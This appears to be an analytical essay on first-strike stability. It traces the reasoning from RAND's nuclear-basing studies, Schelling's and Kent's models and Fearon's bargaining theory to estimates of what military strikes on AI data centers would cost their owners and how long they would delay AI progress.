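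Wohlstetter and Hoffman also estimated how the shelters would hold up against about 300 missiles, roughly the number they thought the Soviet Union could buy for the three-year cost of SAC's medium bombers. They found that the missiles would destroy 30 percent of the bombers in the ordinary shelters and 2 percent in the toughest, though nobody yet knew what the toughest shelters would cost or whether engineers could build them.

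All these shelters depended on the missile's poor aim. A bomber crew that could drop a 25-megaton bomb with a typical error of 1,500 feet would, on average, destroy 33 of the 65 aircraft even at the best-protected base. Wohlstetter and Hoffman expected the shelters to be useful against missiles until about the end of the 1960s, and thought SAC would need other defenses against bombers.

The paper also made the argument about incentives several years before Schelling's books. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote that "a vulnerable SAC is an urgent invitation" and expected unprotected bombers to make both American and Soviet leaders "rather trigger happy."

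By 1956 RAND analysts were working through attacks on the Strategic Air Command using maps, winds and radar coverage. In one, 148 Soviet bombers, about two-thirds of them an older type known as the Bull, flew low along routes that avoided most American radar. Many crews would not have had enough fuel to return home and would have headed for neutral territory or waiting submarines. After allowing for breakdowns, navigation errors and losses, the analysts expected 102 bombs to explode over their targets and destroy 95 percent of the American aircraft. The average warning was about 30 minutes. The attack used only about a fifth of the estimated Soviet force.

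If someone happened to spot the bombers four hours before they arrived, most of the American aircraft would escape, but at most 12 percent would be ready to fight. A second wave of 100 Bull bombers could then attack the airfields where the rest had gone for fuel, crews and weapons.

RAND concluded that the number of bombers before an attack was the wrong measure of deterrence, because a large unprotected force would still lose if the enemy struck first. It recommended about fifty measures, including better radar to the south, faster evacuation, alternate airfields, and shelters against missiles. Together they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on Strategic Air Command and its defense. The analysts also pointed out that bombers, unlike a city, may leave before an attack arrives, so an enemy has to keep the warning short.

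### Six hurdles for a second strike

Most of this work was secret. Wohlstetter (1958) made the argument publicly in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and a shorter version appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. The paper attacked the belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that, even with ten thousand missiles, only a madman would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombers would probably never leave the ground. He put the chance that one would survive such an attack at about one in a million, even if the bombers were at ten separate sites in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater.

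He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.
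6. It must destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated his cities.

A force has to clear every hurdle. If half of it were lost at each hurdle after the first, only about 3 percent would be left to do damage. Making one hurdle easier to clear can also make another harder. For example, a missile submarine is hard for an enemy to find but may also be hard for its own government to reach with an order.

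The United States also could not build more bases than the Soviet Union could hit. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, would cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while the missile that could destroy it would cost perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

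Wohlstetter was especially worried about the Thor and Jupiter, medium-range missiles that the United States was preparing to station with its European allies. They would stand at fixed sites close to the Soviet Union and, if press reports were right, without shelters that could resist a bomb. Crews could not keep liquid oxygen in the missiles for long, so they would be slower to launch than bombers on alert. He thought such missiles might be unable to retaliate but would still have "a potent capability for striking first by surprise." Soviet leaders might not believe that the United States had put them there for defense. Without other forces that could survive to retaliate, he argued, the missiles would tend to provoke a general war rather than deter one.

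Wohlstetter wrote that if both sides were vulnerable in this way, they would be like the two gunfighters Schelling also described. He didn't claim that vulnerability alone would start a war. A Soviet government would compare the risks of attacking and waiting, and waiting might look worse if the government was losing a smaller war, facing revolts in Eastern Europe, or expecting an American attack.

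### What the Air Force changed

Wohlstetter reported that in the early 1950s the Air Force decided to bring many of its bombers home and use the overseas bases mainly for refueling, especially on the return flight. He insisted that it did so because the bombers were vulnerable overseas, not because their range had improved, since the newer bombers could fly little farther than the ones they replaced.

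This was close to what he and his colleagues had recommended, but it is hard to say how much of it they caused. They noted in R-266 that the Air Force was already revising its plans, and attributed this to the growing Soviet stockpile. Officers who had heard the 1953 briefings may have been responding to both the briefings and the stockpile. Nearly all this evidence comes from RAND's own analysts, who had an obvious interest in the answer.

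Later changes were also partial. In 1956 the Air Force planned to increase the number of SAC bases in the United States from 29 to 55 by 1962 and to keep up to a third of the force on alert. RAND thought this inadequate, partly because many of the new bases would be outside or almost outside the warning network. SAC also adopted a procedure called fail-safe, in which bombers took off on an uncertain warning but turned back unless they received a further order to attack. This let them escape without committing the country to war. By 1960 the Air Force had proposed keeping some of its B-52s in the air at all times (Wohlstetter, *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, 1960).

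Some airmen agreed about the problem but favored a different solution. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on the article, agreed that the force left after an attack was what counted, but concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming." The RAND analysts had taken no position on how large SAC should be, but had argued that it needed protection at any size.

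### How delicate was the balance?

Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an American air division on Okinawa, defended the overseas bases in *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War* (Smith, 1959). He observed that missiles would cut the warning time at a base in Kansas from four hours to a few minutes, while bases overseas had never had more than minutes. The overseas bases had therefore become more valuable relative to bases at home.

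He also thought they put a Soviet planner in a dilemma. A missile from Vladivostok takes longer to reach San Francisco than to reach Okinawa. To hit both at once, the Soviet Union would have to fire at San Francisco first, and the Americans on Okinawa could see that missile and destroy Vladivostok before the second launch. If the Soviet Union hit Okinawa first, the explosion would warn the United States.

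Wohlstetter calculated that a missile on a low trajectory would take about 24 minutes to reach San Francisco, and that radar in Alaska could detect it after 11 minutes. The launch against Okinawa would follow three minutes after detection. In that time the Americans would have to interpret the signal, decide on war, send the order, prepare a missile and fly it to Vladivostok, but the flight alone would take more than three minutes. A planner who thought the Americans might fire on a radar signal could instead time his missiles to enter radar coverage everywhere at once, and then the overseas bases would add no warning.

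His deeper disagreement with Smith was over whether to launch missiles on a radar signal at all. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, had told Congress that he would send his alert bombers up without hesitation, because he could call them back if the signal was false. He could not recall a missile, so the missiles would have to "ride out the attack."

Wohlstetter clearly had the better argument on timing. Smith argued on political grounds that allies would feel abandoned if the Americans left. The two men disagreed less about this than Smith supposed, because Wohlstetter called overseas bases indispensable for alliances, limited wars and refueling. He objected to relying on unprotected missiles there to survive a surprise attack.

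It is harder to settle whether the Soviet Union could have carried out the attacks that RAND described. The journalist Joseph Alsop called the aggressor's problem "astronomically difficult," and the diplomat George Kennan thought American concern about surprise attack was obsessive. Wohlstetter showed that Alsop had overestimated the number of SAC bases more than tenfold. But that does not show that Soviet commanders could have sent bombers undetected to dozens of bases within a few minutes of one another, at night, in an operation they could never fully rehearse. The missile threat also grew more slowly than RAND feared. RAND's projection for 1961 included an attack with 250 intercontinental missiles, but by that autumn American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had a few dozen at most.

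The analysts argued that an enemy might attack despite the risks. Japanese planners in 1941 had debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60–40 or 40–60, and Japan attacked anyway. That is a fair warning against relying on an enemy's caution, but Japan was not risking a reply with hydrogen bombs. A Soviet leader would have had to stake his cities on a calculation about radar gaps and American reaction times. The studies make a strong case that SAC was vulnerable to a competent attacker with the forces they assumed, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a Soviet government was close to attempting such an attack.

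Another objection is that SAC never meant to keep its bombers on the ground until the Soviets struck. If its commanders intended to attack as soon as they had warning, the bombers would be gone before the bombs fell, and RAND had modeled the wrong scenario. The American war plan of 1964 included preemptive options, which gives the objection some support. RAND had already considered the argument and saw several problems with it. Signs of a coming attack would be ambiguous, since Soviet forces might be preparing only to defend themselves. A democratic government would need time to consult before starting a war, and its plans could leak. Even a country that planned to strike first would need a protected force to deter the enemy from attacking while it prepared.

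A quick preemptive strike by the United States might have saved many of its bombers. But the bases would have been no less dangerous in a crisis, because Soviet leaders who suspected such a plan would have had one more reason to attack early.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues drew a fairly narrow lesson, which Schelling shared. A country that wants to deter a nuclear attack must protect enough of its forces to strike back, and it is safer if its enemy can do the same. The lesson did not extend to leaving cities exposed. In his reply to Smith, Wohlstetter rejected the theory that defending cities was provocative, and wanted defenses that would limit the damage if deterrence failed. This put him at odds with the reasoning later used to support the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His warning about exposure applied to weapons that could launch an attack but might not survive one, and whose loss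 could leave their owner unable to retaliate.

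## When vulnerable forces invite a first strike

Wohlstetter's studies estimated how much of a force a surprise attack could destroy, but not how frightened a government would have to be to order one. Schelling (1958) tackled that question with a mathematical model in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which he later made a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the book, he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

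### How much fear is enough

Suppose that peace costs a country nothing. Let A be the cost of a war that it starts, B the cost of a war that its enemy starts, and p the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first costs A. Waiting costs B if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is pB. Striking first is better when A is less than pB, which means

p > A/B.

If B is 100 and A is 95, the government would have to be more than 95 percent sure that an attack was coming. If A is 20, it would only have to be more than 20 percent sure. As with the earlier threshold, the result depends on how much of the enemy's force would survive to retaliate. A stays close to B if the enemy's missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, but it may be much lower if its bombers are parked in the open.

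The formula is a little too favorable to the attacker, because it assumes that a first strike works just as well on an enemy who is already launching his own. Some of the missiles may have left by then. If M is the cost when both sides strike at once, the threshold becomes

p > A/(A + B − M).

With A at 20, B at 100 and M at 60, the government would have to put the chance of attack above one in three rather than one in five. Schelling's model has this form. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being the victim at −0.5, which gives a threshold of one-half.

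He wanted to know whether two players' fear of each other could turn a small risk of war into a large one. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both players knew both chances. When each chance was 20 percent, neither player had enough reason to attack and both knew it, so they held back and their fears added no further risk. When one player's chance was 80 percent, the other attacked to forestall him, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacked too. So between rational players who know the odds, the risk of war either stays at its initial level or rises to certainty.

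Nervous players may each become more likely to shoot as they see the other getting more frightened. Schelling found that calm governments could fall into the same spiral through their warning systems. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and a government that guards against one error makes the other more likely. As it grows more afraid, it demands less evidence before it retaliates, so a false alarm becomes more likely to start a war. Its enemy then has more to fear and demands less evidence too.

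In Schelling's model, both sides end up more ready to fire than they would be if they could bargain. When the two sides are alike and the gain from surprise is modest, they would do best with no warning systems at all. But neither could check that the other was keeping such a bargain, because nobody can inspect how long a foreign general will wait to be sure of an attack. Schelling therefore preferred changes that the other side could see, such as a country reducing its own ability to achieve surprise or even paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

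### When waiting has a price

So far, a country that waits and is left alone loses nothing. Now let L be what it loses by waiting even if no attack comes, perhaps because its rival is growing stronger. Striking first pays when

A < pB + (1 − p)L.

If L is smaller than B, this is the same as p > (A − L)/(B − L). The table sets B at 100 and shows how sure of an attack a government would have to be.

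| Loss from waiting (L) | Striking first costs 95 | Striking first costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 94% | 11% |
| 19 | 94% | 1% |
| 25 | 93% | Striking pays with no attack expected |

Once L exceeds A, the government does better by striking even if it knows that its rival has no plans to attack. In this preventive case, reassurance through hotlines, inspections and promises can lower p, but it doesn't reduce L if the rival really is growing stronger. Protecting the rival's retaliatory forces helps in both cases because it raises A. In the column where striking first brings a loss of 95, a preventive attack would make sense only if the loss from waiting were almost as large as the loss from a nuclear war.

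The estimate of L is usually much less reliable than the arithmetic. An essay from the Carnegie Council objects to preventive war because governments can almost never be certain enough that war is inevitable. In the late 1940s, the United States had the only atomic bombs and good reason to expect that the Soviet Union would build its own. Yet according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's archives, the advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing. The paper attributes this mainly to a strong American moral aversion to starting wars. The formula can include that aversion only by adding it to A, and an analyst who counted only bombs and casualties would have left it out.

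### Ten warheads on one missile

How much an attacker loses by striking first depends heavily on the exchange ratio, the amount of enemy capability it destroys for each unit of its own that it uses. Multiple-warhead missiles changed this ratio.

Suppose a warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. If the chances are independent, a silo targeted by two warheads has a 4 percent chance of surviving. Ten missiles with ten warheads each can send two warheads at each of 50 silos, destroying 48 on average. If each silo holds one missile, the attacker destroys 4.8 missiles for each one it fires. With single-warhead missiles, the same attack would take 100 missiles and destroy fewer than half that number. Sending only one at each silo would raise the ratio to 0.8, but the attacker would still use more missiles than it destroyed.

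If two countries have 50 ten-warhead missiles each, whichever strikes first can fire ten missiles and keep 40, with 400 warheads, while leaving the other country about two missiles, with 20 warheads. If they have 50 single-warhead missiles each, the attacker can fire all of its missiles and the other country will still have about ten. Multiple warheads make a missile a more efficient weapon but also a more tempting target, since one hit on a silo can destroy ten warheads.

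The real odds would be worse for the attacker, because the first warhead's explosion might destroy the second before it arrives, and a guidance error might make both miss. The victim might also launch on warning.

The total number of missiles matters too, and larger forces can be safer than small ones, contrary to what most advocates of disarmament supposed. Schelling assumed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, its enemy needs a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A treaty that allows each side only a few missiles could therefore make cheating more rewarding, because a small hidden stock might be enough to disarm the other side.

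Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, described a similar trap in a 2008 memoir published by RAND. At a Harvard–MIT seminar in the early 1960s, two professors proposed that each superpower confine its mobile missiles to a square 50 kilometers on a side, where the other could count them. Kent assumed that each attacking missile would destroy everything within 3.5 square kilometers, and that each side wanted 300 missiles to survive. The fraction surviving an attack by N missiles on an area of T square kilometers would be

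e^(−3.5N/T).

In the proposed area of 2,500 square kilometers, two equal forces could never both meet the goal of 300 surviving missiles. At best about 263 would survive on each side, and building more would only enlarge the attack that each had to withstand. If the area grew to 3,000 square kilometers, both sides could keep 300 with forces of roughly 600 to 1,200 missiles. So an agreement meant to make weapons easier to verify could have made them too easy to destroy, though a modestly larger zone could have prevented this.

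### The Minuteman debate and START II

The arithmetic became a political issue as Soviet missiles grew larger and more accurate. By Kent's figures for mid-1983, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, carrying 2,100 warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles, each counted as carrying ten warheads. With the 0.8 chance used above, 200 SS-18s could have destroyed about 960 Minutemen.

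Even if a Soviet attack had destroyed every silo, the United States would still have had 568 submarine missiles with about 5,200 warheads. The people most worried about Minuteman, such as the former defense official Paul Nitze, accepted this. They feared that a president left with missiles that could hit cities but not silos would not dare to use them, the same doubt that Wohlstetter raised about threats against cities. That doubt may have made striking first somewhat less dangerous for the Soviets than the count of surviving warheads suggests, but a Soviet leader would still have been risking his cities on the chance that an American president would not retaliate.

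The American response made the exchange ratio worse. After President Reagan rejected a plan to move the new MX missiles among many shelters, the United States eventually put 50 of them, with ten warheads each, in fixed silos. By the same arithmetic, ten SS-18s could have destroyed about 48 of these missiles and their roughly 480 warheads. Kent thought the deployment reduced stability. He still considered the Scowcroft Commission's report justifying it a masterpiece for its purpose, which was to find a rationale that politicians could accept.

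Kent had been trying since the 1960s to get negotiators to limit the destructive power of missiles rather than their number. If each side could have 800 units of destructive power, it could put them on 100 large missiles or 800 small ones. An attacker with 800 units could use eight against each large missile but only one against each small one. The arms control agreements of the 1970s instead counted an SS-18 the same as a much smaller Minuteman.

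Negotiators accepted much of this logic after the Cold War. In January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It still allowed them on submarine missiles, which makes sense if the danger comes from putting many warheads where an enemy can find them. The treaty never took effect, and Russia renounced it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States later moved to single warheads on its land-based missiles anyway. The government's 2010 nuclear review justified the change as "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

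### Kent and Thaler's index

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Kent and David Thaler turned this reasoning into a single number for comparing nuclear forces. Kent had long objected to analyses that compared how the Soviets would fare if they attacked with how they would fare at peace. In a crisis, he thought, Soviet leaders might instead compare how badly they would fare if they struck first with how badly they would fare if they struck second, weighted by the chance that the Americans would attack. American leaders would be making the same comparison.

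As Kent gives the method in his memoir for RAND, the cost of a war to one side is

C = D(self) + 0.3 × (1 − D(enemy)),

where D is the fraction of a country's population, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts a side's failure to hurt its enemy as a cost, but a smaller one than damage to itself. Kent chose the weight of 0.3 and allowed for others. If both countries lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

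Each side then has a cost of striking first, C₁, and a cost of striking second, C₂. The index is

(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union).

The index runs from zero, when at least one side can start a war at no cost, to one, when neither side gains by going first. Because peace has a cost of zero, C₁/C₂ equals A/B in the earlier formula, so the index is the product of the two sides' thresholds for attack.

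If two countries have well-protected forces, an attacker might lose 80 percent of what it values and the victim 85 percent. The cost of striking first is then 0.845 and the cost of striking second is 0.91, a ratio of about 0.93, and the index is 0.86. If the forces are so vulnerable that the attacker loses only 20 percent and the victim loses 90 percent, the costs are 0.23 and 1.14, a ratio of about 0.20. Each side would then attack if it put the chance of an enemy strike above about 20 percent, and the index falls to 0.04.

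When Kent and his colleagues applied the method to the forces of the 1980s, they found that neither superpower would gain much by striking first. They also found that putting forces on alert in a crisis could make war less likely. Sending more submarines to sea and dispersing mobile missiles look threatening, but they leave the enemy less to gain from a first strike. Forces that are always hard to find are better still, because nobody has to order an alarming change during a crisis. Kent also found, though he and his colleagues decided not to emphasize it, that cheating on an arms treaty could be stabilizing, since an enemy cannot attack missiles it can't locate.

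In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, Canavan (1997) used a version of the method at Los Alamos National Laboratory to examine single-warhead missiles. One case assumed that each side had 1,000 vulnerable missiles and that each warhead had a 60 percent chance of destroying a missile. With three warheads per missile, the attacker did best to aim about 70 percent of its warheads at enemy missiles, and the ratio of first-strike to second-strike cost was about 0.6. With one warhead per missile, the attacker did best to aim only a quarter of them at enemy missiles, and the ratio was close to 1. When each side had just 100 missiles, three warheads per missile were almost as stable as one.

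That last result differs from Schelling's view that small forces were dangerous because Schelling asked whether enough missiles would survive to deter an attack, while Canavan asked whether a side would fare much better by striking first than by striking second. With few missiles, neither strike does as much damage, so striking first has less of an advantage.

In one case Kent considered, each superpower could shoot down 3,800 ballistic missile warheads. That level of defense would let the Soviet Union survive a missile war only by starting it. If the Soviet Union struck first, 1,200 of its 5,000 accurate warheads would get through, and its defenses could stop all 3,800 warheads the United States had left. If the United States struck first, Soviet defenses would stop all 1,500 of its accurate warheads, and 3,200 warheads in the Soviet reply would get through. When Kent briefed an official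 of the American missile defense program, the official pointed near the least stable part of Kent's chart and said, "This is where we want to be." In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide defenses built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability.

Yet the index is high again if only one country has a nearly perfect defense. The undefended country suffers terribly whether it strikes first or second, and the defended one suffers little either way. Neither gains much from striking first, so the situation counts as stable, even though one country can destroy the other with impunity. The weaker country would have had a strong reason to attack before its rival finished the defense. The index leaves this out because it always assumes that a country loses nothing if peace holds, which makes L zero too.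 It is a good guide to whether fear of imminent attack would lead to war between two existing forces, but a poor one when the balance between them is about to change.

Kent left panic, bad information and misjudged intentions out of the index because he did not believe anyone could quantify them, and he did not claim that the index measured the whole danger of a crisis.

### Do governments really attack out of fear?

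The theory has less historical support than its influence suggests. The political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Governments usually had political reasons to let the other side fire first. In October 1973, for instance, Israel had several hours' warning of an attack but chose not to strike first, largely because Prime Minister Golda Meir feared losing American support.

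*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers a reason for the rarity. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational governments fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. A first-strike advantage creates the second problem, because neither side can credibly promise not to use it.

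Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.2. Let F be the first country's chance of winning if it attacks first and S its chance if the other does. It will accept any share of at least F − 0.2, and its rival will concede up to S + 0.2. A deal exists only if

F − S ≤ 0.4,

which means that the advantage of going first must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war. If attacking first makes no difference and each side has an even chance, any share from 0.3 to 0.7 is better for both than war. If F is 0.6 and S is 0.4, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. If F is 0.9 and S is 0.1, no share will satisfy both.

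An advantage that large is unusual, so Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on the model, does not predict many preemptive wars. It adds that smaller advantages also narrow the range of acceptable deals and can contribute to wars that start for other reasons. Reiter's count of preemptive wars would leave those out, so it may understate how much damage first-strike advantages do.

His sample also contains no nuclear war, and conventional surprise attacks have seldom removed the victim's ability to hit back. The damage from a nuclear war would normally far exceed the value of whatever was in dispute, so in Fearon's model a peaceful deal should be easy to find. A disarming strike is dangerous because it could reduce the attacker's losses as well as improve its chance of winning. The lack of such a strike may be reassuring, but governments also spent heavily to prevent one, by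 bringing bombers home, burying missiles and sending others to sea. So we can't tell from the record how often they would have attacked if they had left their forces in the open.

The preventive motive has a stronger record. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a study of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic era, classes between 19 and 33 percent of them as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. The study uses a different list of wars from Reiter's, so one count can't simply be subtracted from the other. But if only a handful of those 23 wars began with fear of an imminent attack, most of the rest must have begun with fear that an enemy would grow stronger.

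Powell (2006) traces both kinds of war to one mechanism: a large, rapid shift in power makes it impossible to trust that today's bargain will hold. A first strike can cause such a shift in an hour, while a rival's growth may take years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a country on the verge of superintelligence. Either p or L can push a government past the threshold, and historically L seems to have done so more often.

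## What a strike on AI data centers would cost the owner and gain the attacker

A government that attacks because it fears a rival's growing lead in AI is trying to reduce L, the loss it expects from waiting. Bombing data centers would reduce L only until the owner recovered. The strike would cost the owner a very large sum, but the attacker would mostly just gain time.

### The bill for a large site

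The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2, in the United States. SpaceXAI owns the chips there and shares them with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. *Colossus 2*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and company filings, estimates that the site had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026. It then had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch expects the site to reach the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s and a total cost of $58 billion by early 2027.

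Losing Colossus 2 would be a disaster for its owner, but the industry could absorb it. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so Colossus 2's $35.8 billion cost is about two weeks' worth. Losing all the large sites would be harder to absorb. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Replacing them all at Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt would take about $600 billion.

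SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 at the end of February 2025. About a quarter of the site's August 2026 capacity was running within eight months, and the rest within sixteen. An owner whose building survived a strike might restore capacity faster. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* normally allows 150 days to install and connect equipment between when the roof is finished and when operations start. So an attack that ruined the equipment but spared the building might put a site out of action for about five months, if replacements were available.

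Other countries may not be able to build as fast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, assumes that large data centers take several years to build even if all goes well. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, each building has taken about two years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's cost at $6.4 billion and its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $32,000 at Colossus 2. Losing the site would therefore cost China less than losing Colossus 2 would cost its owner, but China would pay about two and a half times as much to replace the same amount of computing power.

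An owner that relies on Huawei for replacement chips might not be able to buy them at all. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

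Companies use these sites to train new models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. A strike would interrupt all three, but the owner could move some of the work elsewhere and choose which work to give up. It could protect the research by cutting off customers, but it would lose revenue, and those customers would lose a service they relied on.

### How much compute sits in how few places

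Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that 13 large American sites held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. By September 2026, Epoch was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent, according to its *AI data centers*. Much of that increase comes from wider coverage, so it doesn't show that compute has become more concentrated. The five largest sites have 28 percent of the power capacity at the 99 sites now in the database, which suggests they hold roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute.

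The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, gives the same doubling time for the world as a whole, so the biggest site is not clearly growing faster than the rest.

AI compute is much more concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though some of it is in other countries.

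### What the strike would leave behind

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. Developers can save new copies during training, so a strike partway through would destroy only the training progress since the last saved copy. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China may already be able to steal such files despite American cybersecurity. In that case, the attacker itself might have a surviving copy.

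After a strike, an owner with a copy of the model would still need chips to run it. A model that served millions of people from a large data center may serve far fewer on the remaining chips. But the owner's researchers would keep their code and their knowledge of which methods work, and they could continue experimenting on those chips.

Their knowledge matters because better algorithms can take the place of chips. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a country loses half its chips but later finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, its effective compute returns to where it started. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and methods for training across many locations will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for progress beyond today's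 frontier. If so, attackers will gain less each year from bombing them.

### Estimating the delay

A 2026 model estimates how much attacks on compute would set back AI development in the United States and China. It uses two milestones, AI that surpasses human AI researchers and superintelligence, and each is assumed to require a certain amount of effective compute. The figures for global compute growth come from a published forecast, and those for each country's share and its distribution among sites come from Epoch. A software progress model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how quickly that compute would produce better algorithms.

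The analyst removed compute from this projection and measured how much later each country would reach the milestones.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50–90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip production only | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect once powerful AI is close |
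| Medium | Existing compute and chip production together | Peak delay not much longer, but the attack remains useful until later |
| Maximal | The same, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | Much more effective than a single attack |

In the scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by no more than three years. The analyst roughly estimates that physical sabotage in general would cause a delay of one to five years. A country determined to keep going would eventually build superintelligence.

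It may seem odd that destroying 90 percent of a country's compute could do so little. The explanation is that most of the compute it will use in a few years does not exist yet. Suppose that the country's compute would have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, the global rate that Emberson reports, and that construction continues on schedule after the attack. If the attacker destroys a fraction d, the time needed to return to the old level is

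ln(1 + d) / ln 3.3 years.

The country would need about four months to regain its earlier stock of compute if the attack destroyed 50 percent of it, and six and a half months if it destroyed 90 percent. Even if the attack destroyed everything, recovery would take seven months, because at this rate the country builds as much in seven months as it had built in all the years before. Projects that were further away are delayed less. If the country would have had enough compute for a project a year after the attack, losing 90 percent of its stock delays the project by about two and a half months. If the project was two years away, the same loss delays it by less than a month.

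The strike model also counts the research that the lost compute would have supported, but the simple version shows why attacking chip production matters so much. If no new chips arrive, the country can't replace the compute it lost, and only better algorithms can help. Such an attack has to come before the country has installed most of the chips it needs, so the attacking government would be starting a war while the evidence that superintelligence was near was still weak.

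### Pooling what is left

The owner's government could also take over the surviving chips. Under the strike model's assumptions, the government would give nine-tenths of them, and of all chips built later, to the leading AI company, which would use them only for research. Doing this in the same month as the medium attack would almost cancel the delay. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

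An attack could leave the leading company with more compute than it had before if the government gives it most of what survives. Suppose the company uses a tenth of the country's compute and an attack destroys half the total. If the government gives the company 90 percent of what remains, it will have 45 percent of the original total, four and a half times its earlier amount. If the attack destroys 90 percent of the total, the same allocation will leave the company with 9 percent, slightly less than it started with.

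Some evidence suggests that companies could do this. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a government would have a large reserve to draw on. Companies already transfer whole data centers by contract. According to Epoch's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a $12.9 billion site that SpaceXAI owns.

Nine-tenths is still probably too high. Google and Amazon use chips of their own design, while Meta and Microsoft mainly use Nvidia's, and a company would need time to adapt its software to all of them. Pooling would also take computing power away from hospitals, banks and other cloud customers just after an attack on their country.

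### Assumptions that could change the result

The strike model assumes that the owner will spend whatever is needed to keep construction on schedule. The analyst admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centers that might be bombed, and assumes the government would pay instead. If it didn't, the delay could be much longer. An attack could also start a war that damaged power supplies and trade. The projection leaves out these effects, all of which would slow the recovery.

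It also assumes that AI research will increasingly speed itself up, so a country with few chips still makes rapid progress in software. Mazarr, who expects more gradual progress, would probably dispute this. If he is right, better algorithms would do less to make up for lost chips.

The model's estimate of China's compute is also open to challenge. It starts at about 14 percent of the global total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that Washington will partly cut off imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. Epoch's figures on Huawei make a decline plausible. But smuggled chips make up perhaps a third of China's compute, so the result depends heavily on how well the United States enforces its rules.

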